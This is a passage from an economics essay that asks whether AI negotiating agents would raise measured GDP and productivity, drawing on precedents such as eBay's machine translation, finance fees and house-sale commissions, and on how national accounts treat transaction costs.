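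Customers still had to buy from an insurer offline and often take a blood test. The websites only compared prices, but that was enough to reduce insurers' margins. AI agents could have a similar effect wherever customers rarely compare prices. Customers could benefit a lot from this even if it added little to output.

### Machine translation on eBay

The closest precedent for AI agents is a translation system that eBay introduced in 2014, because it used AI to remove an obstacle to trade. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, found that the system increased exports on the site by 10.9%. Their 2018 working paper had put the increase at 17.5%. Brynjolfsson, quoted in SciTechDaily, compared the published figure to the effect that making the world 26% smaller would have on trade in these goods.

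The main test covered American sales on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America. When a shopper there searched in Spanish, eBay's system translated the search into English, found matching listings and translated their titles into Spanish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the growth of these exports with that of American eBay exports to other countries. They got similar results when they compared it with the growth of American exports to the same Latin American countries outside eBay.

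The shoppers already had machine translation from Microsoft's Bing Translator. When eBay replaced it with its own system, the share of common searches that language experts judged correctly translated rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. Bing had translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", for example, while eBay's system produced "women's clothing". This modest improvement could have a large effect because a bad translation can keep a shopper from seeing the right product.

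Exports rose most for products that differ from each other, cheap products, listings with long titles and buyers with little experience of eBay. This pattern is consistent with lower search costs. A shopper may not bother to decipher a long description in English to buy a $10 item, but would for a $500 one.

More exports don't necessarily mean equally large gains from trade. Suppose a shopper in Peru would pay $50 for a camera lens that an American sells for $30. Buying it gives the shopper a surplus of $20. But if the shopper would otherwise have bought a local lens and gained $15, the translation adds only $5 to the shopper's surplus, and the American seller's profit comes partly at the local seller's expense. The study measured exports rather than buyers' and sellers' total gains, so it is stronger evidence that easier search produces more cross-border trades than it is for premise 3.

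eBay already had working listings, payments and seller ratings when it replaced its translation system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that companies often have to reorganise their work before AI becomes useful, whereas eBay could make this replacement without asking buyers or sellers to change anything. A negotiating agent needs more cooperation, because the buyer or seller it represents has to instruct it and the other side has to be willing to deal with it.

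### Why finance stayed expensive

The cost of financial services in the United States stayed at roughly 1.5–2% a year of the assets that financial firms handled for other people over about 130 years, according to Thomas Philippon's *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015). Philippon calculated this cost by dividing the firms' total wages and profits by those assets, such as loans, shares and deposits. Computers and telecommunications should have made these services much cheaper, because banks, brokers and fund managers mostly process information.

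Finance can take a growing share of GDP even if it charges a constant percentage of the assets it manages. If those assets equal one year's GDP and cost 2% a year to manage, finance takes 2% of GDP. If they grow to four years' GDP at the same rate, it takes 8%. Philippon found that changes in the quantity of assets explained most of the long swings in finance's share of the economy, which was high in the 1920s, low in the 1960s and high again after 1980.

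Buying 100 shares costs far less than it did in 1960, but investors responded by trading much more. Kenneth French estimated in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008) that between 1980 and 2006 investors spent an average of 0.67% of the American stock market's value each year trying to beat the market. They can't all succeed, because before costs one investor can beat the average only if another falls behind it. Some of this effort makes share prices more accurate, which helps direct money to good companies. Much of the rest is an arms race, like the one between the car buyer and seller who both pay for stronger agents.

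Financial firms and their staff also kept some of the savings. Philippon and Ariell Reshef found, in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), that people in finance earned about as much as similarly educated people elsewhere until 1990 but 50% more by 2006. Part of that premium reflects skill and risk, and part is probably *rent*, meaning pay above what would keep someone in the job. Customers who pay a percentage of their assets may not notice that the work behind the fee has become cheaper.

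The finance industry also took on new and harder work. Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein, in *The Growth of Finance* (2013), traced much of its expansion after 1980 to fund management and lending to households. Assessing a young borrower with no credit history takes more work per dollar lent than assessing a railway. Philippon found that such changes in customers mattered, but after adjusting for them he still didn't find the large long-run fall in costs that better technology would suggest.

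His cost measure doesn't count the benefits of extra lending. If cheaper credit checks let a bank finance 1,000 more sound businesses, surplus and output could rise while the cost per dollar lent stayed the same. But the record is evidence against assuming that customers will pay less for a service because the information behind it has become cheap.

### House sales after listings went online

American home sellers have traditionally paid a commission of 5–6%, which their agent shares with the buyer's agent. Agents once controlled access to the listings, but since the late 1990s buyers have been able to search most of them online. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the average commission had fallen from about 6.1% in 1991 to 5.1% in 2004. House prices nearly doubled over that period, so the commission on a house whose price went from $100,000 to $190,000 would have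 risen from $6,100 to about $9,700. That is an increase of almost 60%, while prices in general rose by about 40%.

Sellers could have hired a cheaper agent, but buyers' agents had pay that depended on which house the buyer chose, so they had a reason to avoid houses with low commissions. Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong studied more than 650,000 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011 (*Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, 2017). Houses with low commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer. The internet let buyers see the listings for themselves, but most still relied on an agent.

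High commissions can also waste labour. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (2003), compared American cities in 1980 and 1990. Where house prices rose, more people became agents, each sold fewer houses, and their earnings hardly changed. For example, if 100 agents each sell ten houses a year at a commission of $6,000 per house, each earns $60,000. If prices and commissions double and another 100 people become agents, each sells five houses and still earns $60,000, but sellers pay $6 million more a year in total for the same 1,000 sales.

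A lower commission is at first a transfer from agents to sellers. If high fees have attracted too many people to the industry, the lower commission can also lead some agents to take other jobs, and the economy gains what they produce there.

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules to settle lawsuits over commissions. Since August 2024, agents' shared listing databases have not been allowed to show how much a seller will pay the buyer's agent, and buyers have had to agree their agent's fee in writing before touring a home. Sellers can still offer to pay that fee outside the databases. The average buyer's agent commission was about 2.4% both shortly before the change and in mid-2025, according to the brokerage Redfin, though habits may take longer to change.

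Online listings did not stop buyers' agents from avoiding houses with low commissions. An AI agent that charged the buyer a flat fee would have no reason to avoid them, so it could weaken this practice, as long as the buyer didn't also need a human agent to get a viewing or close the sale.

### What separated the cases

Cheaper communication created the most surplus where goods had been going to the wrong place, many intermediaries competed, and lack of information was the main barrier to trade. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

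| | Were goods wasted or misdirected? | Did intermediaries or sellers compete? | Was the main obstacle removed? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Yes | Yes | Yes | New surplus for both sides |
| Cotton | Yes | Yes | Yes | New surplus |
| Life insurance | Little sign of it | More after the sites appeared | Yes, for comparing prices | Transfer to buyers |
| eBay exports | Some buyers missed suitable products | Yes | Yes | More trade, total surplus unmeasured |
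| Finance | Sometimes | Weakly on fees | Only in part | More activity, little fall in unit cost |
| House sales | Little sign of it | Weakly on fees | No | Commissions stayed high |

Competition affects both the size of the gain and who gets it. The telegraph would still have helped a monopolist in the cotton trade time shipments, but the monopolist could have kept exports low to protect the price gap. In Kerala, a crew that learned of a better price could sail to another beach.

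Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since the fish and cotton cases met all three. They may also overstate the usual effect of cheaper communication, because economists are more likely to study a market that changed dramatically than one that didn't change.

The conditions still help to sort the likely uses of AI agents. The discount Walmart got on shopping carts looks like a transfer, as most of the fall in life-insurance prices was. The used-car auctions Larsen studied partly resemble the fish markets, because many cars stay with sellers who value them less than the top bidder does. But those bidders and sellers could already talk by telephone, and faster messages wouldn't have revealed either side's price limit.

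## What national accounts record when bargaining gets cheaper

GDP would have included only some of the gains in those six cases. When Kerala's crews sold fish that they used to dump, households' spending on it counted as output, but the time that comparison sites saved insurance buyers did not. Whether official statistics record the rise in output, as premise 4 claims, therefore depends on what kind of gain AI agents bring.

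### The size of the transaction sector

Trading already takes up a large part of measured output. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, estimated that the American transaction sector grew from 24% of gross national product (GNP) in 1870 to 47% in 1970. GNP, which counts what a country's residents produce at home or abroad, is close to GDP for the United States.

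Wallis and North defined a buyer's transaction costs as everything the buyer spends that the seller does not receive. A seller's transaction costs were those that would disappear if the seller sold to themselves. Much of this is unpaid time, which they couldn't observe, so they added up only the part that people earn money for. They counted all the resources that wholesalers, shops, banks, insurers and estate agents use, plus the wages of managers, foremen, clerks, salespeople, accountants, lawyers and guards in other industries and in government. They left out delivery, because a sofa in the living room is a different product from a sofa in the shop.

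Wholesale and retail trade rose only from 16% to 18% of GNP over the century. Finance, insurance and property grew from 4% to 12%, and transaction staff inside other private firms from 2% to 10%.

The trend depends on which jobs count as transacting. In Wallis and North's count, such jobs rose from 15% of the workforce in 1900 to 38% in 1970. In a comment published with their chapter, Lance Davis removed clerks and added farmers, because farmers manage their own businesses. On his count, the share fell from 32% to 22% over the same period.

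A large transaction sector is not necessarily wasteful. In an example based on Davis's, storage costs $2 a unit when every producer keeps its own stock. A dealer opens a central warehouse, which cuts storage to $1, and charges 50 cents for the service. Transaction costs rise from nothing to 50 cents, but the total cost falls from $2 to $1.50. Wallis and North similarly attributed much of the sector's growth to specialisation, which leads people to buy from strangers and so to need more contracts and inspections. Some of the growth also came from unpaid work becoming paid, as when a family hires an agent instead of looking for a house itself.

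### Should these costs count as output?

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounts, had argued that some spending that statisticians counted as final output was really a cost of producing other things. His examples included commuting and payments to employment agencies. Wallis and North (1988), in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?*, tested how much this objection mattered for the transaction sector. Their figures are in 1958 prices:

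| What they removed from GNP | GNP in 1870 | GNP in 1970 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $23.1 billion | $722.5 billion | 3.50% |
| The whole transaction sector | $17.3 billion | $397.4 billion | 3.18% |
| Final output of trade, finance, insurance and property | $20.3 billion | $592.5 billion | 3.43% |
| Final output of finance, insurance and property only | $22.7 billion | $687.1 billion | 3.47% |

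Subtracting the whole sector from GNP removes too much, because some of its output was never counted as a separate final product. For example, the cost of a car factory's purchasing clerk is already part of the price of the car. Businesses also bought about 40% of what trade, finance, insurance and property firms produced in 1970, and statisticians had already subtracted those purchases when calculating GNP. Wallis and North assumed the same percentage for 1870, but noted that 20% or 60% would lead to the same conclusion.

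Kuznets himself treated shops' margins as final output. If trade is kept in final output for that reason, as in the last row, growth falls by only 0.03 percentage points a year.

Wallis and North estimated that about 56% of the transaction sector served exchange between or within firms. They argued that profit-seeking firms choose to pay most transaction costs, in reply to the historian William Parker, who had called these costs "sheer, reckless, glorious spendthrift waste". In national accounts, most of the costs bargaining agents could cut are therefore costs of making something else, so cutting them changes GDP only if people then make more of something.

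### A firm replaces its negotiators

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) can calculate American GDP by adding up final spending, incomes, or the value that each industry adds to what it buys. Suppose a furniture maker sells $10 million of furniture a year to households and replaces negotiators who earn $1 million with software that costs $50,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to households | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |
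| Timber | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Negotiating software | $0 | $0.05 million |
| Negotiators' wages | $1.00 million | $0 |
| Other wages | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Profit | $1.00 million | $1.95 million |
| Value added by the furniture maker | $6.00 million | $5.95 million |

The software company adds the missing $50,000 of value, so GDP is the same as before. Households buy the same furniture, and $950,000 of income moves from the negotiators to the firm's owners. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, the total price of the furniture and nominal GDP both fall by $950,000, but real GDP doesn't change.

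Output per hour does rise. If the furniture maker and its suppliers used 200,000 hours of work a year, and the negotiators accounted for 20,000 of them, cutting those hours raises output per hour from $50 to almost $56. GDP rises only if the negotiators produce something else. If they find jobs in which they add $800,000 of value, GDP rises by that amount. If they stay unemployed, GDP doesn't change.

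The $50,000 may also enter GDP directly. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) classifies software as investment, a final product, if a firm uses it in production for at least a year. A licence that lasts that long would therefore add $50,000 to GDP. An agent that the firm's own programmers wrote for $50,000 would add the same amount, because BEA values in-house software at its production cost. A service the firm pays for per negotiation would more naturally count as an intermediate input, as in the table. If a foreign company supplied that service, GDP would fall by $50,000, because households would spend the same on furniture but more of its value would come from abroad.

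### A household stops haggling

A buyer who no longer spends evenings bargaining over a car gains time that GDP does not count. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) excludes housework, do-it-yourself projects and care of family members from production. Haggling for oneself is the same kind of unpaid service. According to CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, the international System of National Accounts, which most countries follow, also generally excludes services that household members perform for each other without pay. It does include goods that people produce for their own use, such as home-grown vegetables, and the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves.

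CarEdge says its $40-a-month agent saves a buyer five hours, which are worth $125 at $25 an hour. GDP includes the $40 as consumer spending but not the $125. If the buyer uses the five hours to do extra paid work at $25 an hour, GDP rises by $125. If the buyer spends them with family, neither GDP nor output per hour changes, because time spent haggling never counted as hours worked.

BEA says it leaves unpaid household work out of GDP because the work has little effect on the rest of the economy and because counting it would make GDP less useful for tracking booms and recessions. If GDP counted this work, a worker who lost a job and spent the time repainting the house would seem to have replaced part of the lost output, so a recession would look milder than it was.

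### A $20,000 commission becomes a $200 fee

House sales differ from the furniture case because the commission is a final product. BEA and the international standard both count brokers' commissions on homes as investment, along with other costs of transferring ownership, such as title insurance and legal fees. If a seller pays an AI agent $200 instead of paying human agents $20,000, nominal GDP falls by $19,800 until the people who used to do the work produce something else.

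What happens to real GDP depends on the deflator. BEA divides spending on commissions by a producer price index for residential real estate brokerage, and it treats a change in quality as a change in quantity. Suppose 1,000 sellers switch, so that their spending falls from $20 million to $200,000, and that the index stood at 100 before:

| How the index treats the AI agent | Index afterwards | Real brokerage output afterwards |
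|---|---|---|
| As the same service | 1 | $20 million |
| As 40% of the same service | 2.5 | $8 million |
| As a different service | 100 | $0.2 million |

In the first row, sellers get the same service for 1% of the price, so real output doesn't change at first. It rises once the former estate agents find other work. In the last row, an industry seems to have almost vanished. The middle row may be closest to the truth if the AI agent handles offers and paperwork but the seller has to show visitors around. It isn't clear from BEA's description of its method how the index should treat such an agent, so somebody would have to judge how much of the old service it provides.

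The spending figure could also be wrong. Between its most thorough estimates, BEA multiplies the number of houses sold by their average price and an estimated average commission rate. If 1,000 houses sell for $400,000 each and the estimated rate is 5%, it records $20 million of commissions. If half of the sellers have switched to AI agents that charge $200 and the rest still pay 5%, the true figure is $10.1 million. BEA would eventually correct the error using revenue data from the Economic Census, which takes place every five years.

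DBnomics' *Brokers' commissions and other ownership transfer costs* (2025) puts the whole category at $178 billion in 2024, or about 0.6% of GDP, below its peak of $233 billion. In BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Structures* (2025), real output in this category fell by 18.8% in 2022 and 20.8% in 2023, as higher mortgage rates reduced the number of sales. The quantity of brokerage fell in those years, whereas a switch to AI agents would mostly lower its price. Real GDP would be misleading if the price index did not separate the two.

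By contrast, if an agent negotiated a lower fee for arranging the mortgage, income would shift from lender to homeowner without changing GDP. BEA treats a homeowner as running a small business that provides housing, and it records loan fees as a current expense of that business, like the furniture maker's timber.

### Second-hand goods

Project Deal's 186 sales totaled just over $4,000 but, like the resale of a used car, added nothing to GDP, because BEA defines GDP to include only what an economy produces in a given period. If the buyer of the broken folding bicycle valued it at $90 and the seller valued it at $40, the sale created $50 of surplus that GDP does not count.

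If Anthropic had charged a 5% fee on every sale, about $200 would have counted toward GDP, because the international definition of production that BEA quotes includes "margin services", which are what a go-between provides. Dealers' margins on used equipment count for the same reason, as does the $2,177 that CarMax makes on a used car. If the buyer and seller instead used agents to deal directly for a $40 fee, GDP would at first be $2,137 lower, even if the buyer were just as happy with the car.

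Second-hand trade can also replace new production. A person who buys the old bicycle instead of a new $300 one reduces demand for bicycles made this year. Agents that make it easy to sell unused belongings could make people better off while slowing GDP growth.

### Discounts that price surveys miss

For most products, real output is spending divided by a price index. Spending figures come largely from firms' sales, and price indexes come from separate surveys, so a negotiated discount can affect one but not the other.

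Suppose a chain sells 1,000 refrigerators a month at $1,000 each. Buyers' agents then negotiate an average discount of $50, so monthly sales fall from $1 million to $950,000, although the chain still sells 1,000 refrigerators. If the price index reflects the discount, it falls from 100 to 95 and real output stays at $1 million. If the price survey records the list price instead, the index stays at 100 and real output appears to fall by 5%.

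Missed discounts distort measured growth only when their size or reach changes. If customers had always got 5% off, the price index would be too high by the same percentage every month, and measured growth would be correct. The error in growth is greatest while agents are spreading. Suppose that over five years they come to handle a fifth of consumer spending and win 5% off it, and that price surveys miss all of these discounts. Measured real consumption would end up 1% too low, so its measured growth would be about 0.2 percentage points too low each year. Consumption is about two thirds of American GDP, so measured GDP growth would be about 0.13 points too low.

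The actual error could be much smaller, because a survey that asks firms what recent customers paid would pick up a haggled price. Collecting prices from websites would be less reliable. When Instacart showed shoppers four different prices for the same eggs, a price collector would have seen only one. If sellers also raised list prices to leave room for haggling, an index based on those prices would show inflation that most buyers didn't experience, and real output would again look too low.

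When one firm sells to another, a discount's effect on nominal GDP depends on whether the product is an intermediate input or an investment. If Walmart gets $3,000 off a bill for fleet services, an intermediate input, its supplier's value added falls by $3,000 and Walmart's rises by $3,000, so nominal GDP doesn't change. If Walmart gets $3,000 off shopping carts that it books as equipment, the carts count as investment and nominal GDP falls by $3,000. Real GDP should stay the same, provided the producer price index reflects the discount.

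### Work that moves between firms, markets and homes

Coase's reasoning implies that firms would buy more from other firms instead of producing it themselves, but this shift would leave GDP mostly unchanged. If a manufacturer closes its cleaning department and pays a contractor the same $500,000, the cleaners' work is still part of the cost of the manufacturer's goods.

*Gross output* does rise. It is the total of all industries' sales before statisticians subtract what firms buy from each other, so it counts the cleaning once as the contractor's revenue and again in the price of the goods. According to BEA, American gross output was $29.2 trillion in 2012, while GDP was $16.3 trillion. If AI agents led firms to break up into smaller companies that traded with each other, gross output and the number of business deals could grow quickly without any growth in GDP.

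GDP changes when work moves between the home and the market. A family that uses an agent to find a cleaner for $100 a week adds $5,200 a year to measured output, although its house may be no cleaner than when family members did the work. Measured output falls when a car buyer stops paying a human broker $500 and uses a free AI agent instead. Over the century that Wallis and North studied, some bargaining and search moved from the home into the market, which raised measured output. AI agents could partly reverse this shift.

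BEA corrects for one large shift of this kind. It estimates the rent owner-occupiers would pay for their own homes, so that GDP doesn't fall when tenants buy the homes they rent. It makes no similar estimate for the work people take over from a broker.

### The case that AI's gains go unrecorded

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, describe the growth of the AI economy as "largely invisible in conventional statistics". Their estimates for the United States appear in a longer paper, Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), and rest on three steps:

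1. They estimated how much AI computing took place from data centres' use of electricity, and valued it at the price of renting the chips. Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.
2. They tracked the cheapest price for AI text at a fixed level of performance on benchmarks. It fell by about 97% a year. Because models' answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, they put the fall in the effective price at 94%.
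3. They divided spending by price. A dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output each year, so the output that users received grew about 39-fold a year. Including the training of new models, which grew more slowly, AI production rose by more than 2,000% a year.

Little of this shows in GDP. Businesses use most AI as an intermediate input, and the spending is scattered across industries such as cloud computing and professional services. The price of AI at a given quality also falls almost as fast as the quantity rises, so revenue grows much more slowly than output. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in quality had passed straight into final products, it would have boosted real GDP by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that errors in measuring AI have so far had a material effect on headline GDP.

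Statisticians have missed new services before. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that the official American price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones. They also cite later research by David Byrne and colleagues and by Chad Syverson, which concluded that such errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be different eventually. Earlier technologies helped people to work, so the number of people limited the gains, but that limit weakens if AI replaces labour.

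Their quality adjustment overstates value. In 2023 prices, their "AI GDP", which covers everything the AI sector adds, rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the American economy. The blog Conversable Economist points out that such adjustments measure what a product can do rather than what buyers think it is worth, and that extra speed and power may be worth less and less.

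If agents for a car's buyer and seller use extra computing to haggle for 16 times as long over the same $2,000 surplus, AI GDP rises, but neither the car's value nor the surplus increases. Ordinary GDP is a better measure here when businesses pay for the computing, because it subtracts their intermediate inputs.

A different argument concerns free AI services. DeLong's *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy* republishes and endorses an essay by Dan Davies about Google's plans for AI-powered search. Davies finds the new search useful but wouldn't pay for it. He argues that Google already charges advertisers as much as they will bear, and that if it shows him more advertisements, other websites will show him fewer. Google might still invest heavily, because a monopolist earning 100 would rather spend money and earn 90 than do nothing and see its earnings fall to 50. The main result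 would be a benefit to users that nobody pays for. DeLong adds that advertising is an intermediate product, so it affects real GDP mainly by helping people find products that suit them better.

Free shopping agents could save their users time and money but add little to GDP, because the companies that provide them would earn advertising revenue at the expense of other websites. Building the data centres would still add to GDP as investment, less the value of imported chips. GDP could therefore grow during the construction boom even if the agents contributed little later.

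### What people would want in return for giving up an agent

Economists can estimate the value of free products by asking people how much money they would want to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues use this method in *GDP-B* (2025), which proposes adding such benefits to GDP. Some participants lose access and receive the money, which gives everyone a reason to answer honestly. The researchers estimate that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

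Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. That was equal to about 0.3% of GDP, and many times what the leading AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States that year.

These methods could overstate the benefit of bargaining agents, because part of what a user gains is a transfer from sellers. Suppose someone would want $30 a month to give up a free shopping agent that saves them $10 worth of time and gets them $20 in discounts. Sellers lose the $20, so only the $10 is new surplus, but a measure that covers only consumers would count all $30.

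In an arms race, adding up what each side would accept to give up a stronger agent can produce a positive value even when the agents leave the two sides worse off overall. In the earlier example, a buyer and a seller who both pay for stronger agents end up with $800 each. Either would want $300 to go back to a basic agent while the other kept the stronger one, because their gain would fall to $500. The two answers add up to a value of $600 for the stronger agents, but the pair would be $400 better off in total if neither had one.

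Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern among American students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone to give it up, themselves included.

The usual reply to complaints that GDP misses these benefits is that it was never a measure of welfare. Governments use it to forecast tax revenue and to judge whether the economy is overheating or in recession. A finance ministry can tax the $40 that a car buyer pays for an agent but not the five hours the buyer saves. This is a good defence of GDP, but it also means that time savings and better-chosen purchases can't support the claim that agents raise measured output. The gains most likely to appear in GDP are those that let firms produce more for final buyers with the same workers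 and machines.

Statisticians can record other gains in *satellite accounts*, which they publish alongside GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey propose one for AI. BEA already has one for household production, in which it values unpaid work, including shopping, mainly by multiplying the hours people spend on it by a domestic worker's wage. If an agent saved a buyer five hours of shopping and that wage were $15 an hour, the account would show $75 less household output, even though the buyer bought the same car.

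## Estimating the effect on aggregate productivity

When a firm makes the same deals with fewer people, the people it no longer needs for bargaining can do other work, and their output there counts in GDP. This saving depends on how much labour now goes into bargaining and how much of it agents could replace. Agents may also bring about trades that would not otherwise happen, but the value of those trades is much harder to estimate.

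### The labour saved on existing deals

In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much an economy gains when one part becomes more productive. *Hulten's theorem* states that growth in an economy's total factor productivity is the sum of each activity's productivity growth, weighted by that activity's sales as a share of GDP.

Suppose a mill sells $40 worth of steel to a car maker, which sells $100 worth of cars to households. GDP is $100, so the weights are 0.4 for steel and 1 for cars. If both become 1% more productive, the mill saves 40 cents' worth of resources and the car maker saves $1, so the economy can produce 1.4% more. The weights add up to more than 1 because cars benefit from both improvements.

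The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which markets have already put every worker and machine where they are most valuable. An hour of labour that the mill no longer needs is then worth the same wherever it is used next, so the calculation doesn't depend on where it goes. The result is exact only for small changes.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of the theorem to AI as a whole. The estimate, which first circulated in 2024, has four steps:

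1. AI could affect about 20% of the work that Americans do, measured by pay.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which is 4.6% of all work.
3. In early experiments with writing and customer service, AI cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so total costs fall by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or a little over 0.06 percentage points a year.

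Acemoglu also allows for tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments, which lowers the gain to about 0.53%.

The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* contrasts this result with the much larger effects that many other economists predict. Acemoglu describes four ways AI could raise productivity: taking over more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The 0.66% comes only from the first two. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists several higher estimates, including 1.5% by 2035 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which also assumes that AI spreads gradually. Martin Baily and colleagues expect a peak gain of 0.5 points a year, assuming AI spreads as widely as information technology did in the late 1990s. None of these estimates separates bargaining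 agents from other uses of AI.

The same method gives a rough figure for bargaining. Suppose that negotiating and contracting use resources worth 2% of GDP, that agents can do half of this work, and that they save 60% of the cost of that half. The saving is 2% × 50% × 60%, or 0.6% of GDP. If agents spread over ten years, they add 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, but output stays 0.6% higher. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $180 billion a year.

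These three inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them:

| Resources used for bargaining | Share that agents can do | Cost saved on that share | One-time gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 50% | 60% | 0.60% |
| 0.5% of GDP | 50% | 60% | 0.15% |
| 5% of GDP | 50% | 60% | 1.50% |
| 2% of GDP | 20% | 60% | 0.24% |
| 2% of GDP | 80% | 60% | 0.96% |
| 2% of GDP | 50% | 20% | 0.20% |
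| 2% of GDP | 50% | 90% | 0.90% |
| 0.5% of GDP | 20% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 5% of GDP | 80% | 90% | 3.60% |

The 0.6% in the first row is almost as large as Acemoglu's estimate for every use of AI combined. With Acemoglu's 23% and 14.4% in place of the 50% and 60%, the gain from bargaining would be only 0.07%. His inputs are probably too low for today's agents, because the 14.4% is based on language models that are now several years old and the 23% on a study of computer vision. But few firms have published how much time their staff spend instructing an agent and checking its deals, so there is little evidence for a figure as high as 60% either.

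Data on occupations offer a rough check on the 2%. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the country has about 600,000 buyers and purchasing managers, 1.6 million sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing, 860,000 lawyers and 500,000 estate agents. At the typical pay for each job, together they earn about $325 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP. With benefits such as health insurance, they cost about 1.6% of GDP.

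Only part of that pays for bargaining, because lawyers also go to court and sales representatives also demonstrate products. If the four groups spend a third of their time negotiating and contracting, that time costs about 0.5% of GDP. For the total to reach 2%, the time that managers, recruiters and business owners spend bargaining would have to cost three times as much. The transaction sector that Wallis and North measured was far larger, but most of it was other work, such as running shops and insuring houses.

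The calculation also assumes that firms bargain as much as before. In the first example, agents cut the cost of half of all bargaining from 1% of GDP to 0.4%. If the two sides respond by negotiating twice as long over the same deals, that bargaining costs 0.8% of GDP, and the saving shrinks from 0.6% to 0.2%. If they negotiate two and a half times as long, the saving falls to zero.

Finally, the 0.6% estimate holds only if the people whom agents replace find work as valuable as their old jobs. If their new work is worth 20% less on average, the estimate falls to 0.48%. If some of them stop working, it falls further.

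### Trades that don't happen yet

Hulten's theorem weights each activity by its current sales, so it gives no weight to a trade that nobody makes today. Economists estimate the value of such trades with a *demand curve*, which ranks buyers by how much they would pay, from most to least.

Suppose a machine part costs $100 to make and sells for $100, but arranging each purchase also takes $20 worth of the buyer's time. At this full cost of $120, firms buy 1,000 parts, and they would buy ten more for each $1 drop in the full cost. If agents cut the cost of arranging a purchase to $8, firms save $12 on each of the original 1,000 parts, or $12,000 in total, and buy 120 more parts.

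The new buyers' gains range from nearly $12, for those who value the part at almost $120, to nothing, for those who value it at $108. These gains form a triangle under the demand curve, 120 parts wide and $12 high, so they total $720. This is much less than the $12,000 because a small cost deters only buyers who hardly wanted the part.

The triangle matters more if the price is well above the cost of production. Suppose the seller has little competition and charges $150:

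| | Part sells for $100 | Part sells for $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's full cost before agents | $120 | $170 |
| Buyer's full cost with agents | $108 | $158 |
| Saving on the original 1,000 parts | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Surplus from the 120 extra parts | $720 | $6,720 |

The price is $150, and the new buyers value the part at between $158 and $170. Making the part and arranging the sale uses only $108 of resources, so each extra sale creates at least $50 of surplus, which goes to the seller as profit. The saving on existing purchases is the same in both columns, so an estimate based only on saved labour would miss most of the difference between them.

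But the extra parts take labour and steel that could have been used elsewhere. If another firm would have used the same $12,000 worth of resources to make goods that sell for $18,000, the economy loses $6,000 of surplus from those goods, and the net gain from the extra parts is again $720. New trades are especially valuable only if they move resources from products with low markups to products with high ones, so high prices alone are not enough.

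David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi generalised this point in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020). They split productivity growth in an economy with markups and other distortions into two parts. The first is the direct effect of better technology, calculated with weights based on costs instead of the sales weights in Hulten's theorem. The second is the effect of moving resources between firms, which Hulten's theorem leaves out because it is zero in an efficient economy.

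The second part can be large. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from such shifts, as firms with high markups gained market share. These firms had been producing too little because their high prices turned away customers who would have paid more than the cost of production. Baqaee and Farhi also estimated that removing all markups would raise American productivity by about 15%, compared with about 0.1% in a 1954 calculation by Arnold Harberger.

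Agents could remove only a small part of that loss, and they could also make it worse. Suppose one supplier makes a part for $60 and charges $100, while another makes it for $95 and charges $98. An agent that looks for the lowest price switches to the second supplier and saves the buyer $2, but making the part now takes $35 more labour and materials. If the agent instead bargains the first supplier down to $97, the buyer saves $3 and the more efficient supplier keeps the order. The first supplier could also match the $98 price without haggling if it knew about it.

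A study of prices alone couldn't determine which of these happens more often, because the buyer pays less in both cases.

### From one market to the whole economy

Larsen found that failed bargaining cost used-car dealers and large institutions 12–23% of their potential gains from trade. This percentage can't be applied directly to GDP because it is a share of surplus, which is only part of what people pay. Most products also have a fixed price, so buyers and sellers don't bargain over them.

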